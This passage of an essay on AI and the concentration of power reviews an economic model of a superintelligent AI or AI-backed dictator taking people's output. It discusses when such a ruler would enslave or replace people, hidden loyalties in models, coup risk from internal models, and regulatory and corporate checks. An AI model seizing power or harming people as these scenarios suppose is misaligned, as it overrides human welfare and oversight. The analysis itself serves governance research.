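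In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Henry Thompson (2026) applies this idea to an AI that is stronger than any government and gives no weight to human welfare, but wants something people produce. His example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips. The argument applies equally to a human dictator with an army of loyal machines.

Thompson begins with a government that can still punish the AI. If people lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, the threat is believable and the AI buys its zinc instead of stealing it. He then removes this protection and considers three weaker positions. In all three, it matters whether the ruler is patient, meaning it cares enough about future gains.

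| Situation | What restrains the ruler | If the ruler is patient | If the ruler is impatient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several rulers compete | People can move to a rival | It takes a moderate share | It takes everything, and people leave for a rival that takes less |
| One ruler with a lasting stake | People who lose everything produce less | It takes a moderate share | It takes everything, then whatever people still produce |
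| A ruler with no lasting stake | People produce only what they need | It pays in advance for more | It ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

Whether a ruler does better by taking a steady share or by seizing everything at once depends on the ruler's patience. Suppose a village grows 100 tonnes of grain a year, and its ruler can take either 40 tonnes every year or all 100 now and only 10 a year afterwards. If the ruler values a tonne of grain in any year at 90% of a tonne the year before, the steady share is worth 400 tonnes today and taking everything is worth 190. At 50%, the steady share is worth 80 tonnes and taking everything is worth 110. The two choices are equal at two-thirds.

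Thompson says human welfare gets worse with each step, and a simple example shows why it might. Villagers who grow 100 tonnes of grain and can sell it freely get its full value. If rulers have to compete for villagers, they might take only 20 tonnes and leave 80. A single ruler could take 40 and leave 60. If raiders might come at any time and had no interest in next year's crop, the villagers might grow only the 30 tonnes they needed to survive.

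Thompson's equations do not establish this steady decline. People do worse under a single ruler than under competition only when the ruler is impatient and they have nowhere to flee. With a patient ruler, the two outcomes are the same, because the size of the moderate share is fixed in advance. Thompson describes rulers competing to take less, but in the model they cannot. In the last case, a patient ruler pays people the full price, the best outcome for them anywhere in the model.

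The last case, a surprisingly good one, comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Raiders cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, so people can refuse to produce a surplus until they are paid. But Thompson's game ends when they deliver the goods. A ruler who could return the next day might take back the payment, and people who expected that would have less reason to accept the deal.

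The rest of the argument depends on people producing something the ruler wants and cannot get more cheaply. Suppose machines could farm the village's land, cost 100 tonnes to install and bring the ruler 60 tonnes a year, starting this year. After the installation cost, they are worth 500 tonnes to the patient ruler, compared with 400 from taxing the villagers, so the ruler would do better to remove the villagers. An impatient ruler would value the machines at only 20 tonnes and would do better to take the harvest. Patience, which protects people in Thompson's examples, gives the ruler a reason to replace them here.

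Thompson replies that even an AI better than people at everything might leave dull work to them and use its own computing power for something harder. This is comparative advantage, the economic principle that explains why a surgeon who types quickly may still hire a typist. But the principle does not guarantee that the typist will earn enough to live on. If a person's work is worth less to the ruler than the land, food and energy that keep the person alive, the ruler gains by using those resources elsewhere.

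The kind of AI that would make a ruler secure could also make people unnecessary. Forethought warns that loyal AI might keep a dictator in power indefinitely, which would give the dictator the long view that Olson thought restrained settled bandits. But a dictator whose machines did all the work would not depend on what people produced, and so would lack the settled bandit's reason to protect them. Thompson's argument is therefore more reassuring about a period when AI is strong enough to rule but people's work is still needed than about the full automation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

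Avoiding the worst outcome is also a low standard. Thompson accepts that his patient AI might enslave people, feeding and educating them only as much as raised their output. If the AI wanted nothing from people but harmed them as a side effect, he suggests they could pay it to stop, as the factory's neighbours could in Coase's theory. But they would need something valuable to offer, and they might have little left.

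Some researchers hope to make AI safer by training it to care only about the near future, so that it has less reason to seek power. Thompson usefully warns that if such an AI already had power, it would also have less reason to use it gently. Both claims can be true, because the first is about whether an AI seeks power and the second is about how it uses power it already has.

### State control or many developers

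If the state took over the most advanced AI to stop a company chief from seizing power, a president would control the models and computing power as well as the armed forces. Forethought argues that with only one project, no outsider would be skilled enough to check it for hidden loyalties, and the whole government would depend on one supplier. A single project would also have no competitors pushing it to share its best models.

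Several private AI developers would act as a check on one another and on the state, but they would also face commercial pressure to test less and release sooner. A central project could reduce that pressure and might be better at keeping models away from hostile governments. Davidson thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the lightly regulated companies of 2025, but that several well-regulated companies would be safer still.

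Regulation can reduce the conflict between these aims because the state can make AI companies follow the same rules without owning them. In Alexander's fish farm example, a law requiring filters would end the trap without putting all the farms under one owner. But whoever enforces such a law for AI gains power over every developer, so the law's design matters.

Companies can also divide power internally. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Anthropic did so before it sold shares to the public. It created five classes of common stock and offered investors only one. A trust, whose members may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company of their own. They have promised to give away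 80% of their wealth in Anthropic, and can do so without losing control. Their control ends if the number of co-founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

This arrangement makes it easier for Anthropic to resist investors who want quick profits, but it also prevents investors from removing founders who misuse their power. The founders may restrain one another, which is an advantage over control by one person. The trust is another check, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. None of these voting rules would reveal a loyalty hidden in a model, so the people who vote would have to learn of it from auditors or staff before they could act.

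Congress has moved towards stronger public control. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan's support. It would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with requirements that depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on a separate bill by September (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

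By early December there were three major proposals for regulating AI, none of them law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

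A regulator that can block a model could stop a reckless company, but the president can fire the head of the Commerce Department at will. A president could threaten to withhold approval from a company that refused an unrelated demand. Courts could limit this if the law required the regulator to publish its reasons and let companies appeal quickly. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, which leaves some power with the states.

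Requiring approval before release would also do little about a model that a company never releases. An executive planning a coup would want the most capable model for private use, and Forethought considers internal models one of the main dangers. Evaluators inside the company would be more likely to notice such use. They would be a stronger safeguard if they reported to Congress as well as to the president's officials, since a president might be the person they needed to expose.

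Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to change the goals of companies and governments as well as the AI they use. They argue that an AI perfectly aligned with a harmful organisation will help it do harm. In their example, a person wants meaningful friendships, but each step replaces that goal with a cruder proxy. A social media platform measures time spent using it, the company turns that into a count of daily users, and investors judge the company by its quarterly revenue.

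Their remedy is to describe people's values in more detail, including the reasons behind them, so that a system could tell a lasting value from a passing impulse. They apply the idea to five areas: AI that looks after users' values, AI agents that understand social norms, negotiation that benefits everyone involved, markets that preserve what people find meaningful, and democratic regulation that can keep up with technology. Most of this is still theoretical.

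Better descriptions of values could help an organisation that wants to serve people but relies on a poor proxy for what they want. They would help much less against a leader who understands what people want and prefers to ignore it. The proposal for faster democratic regulation is more relevant here, because a leader can entrench their power while rules take years to change. But faster government can be dangerous if it means fewer people have to agree. An emergency law that takes effect in a day might stop a coup by a company, but a president might also use one to complete a coup.
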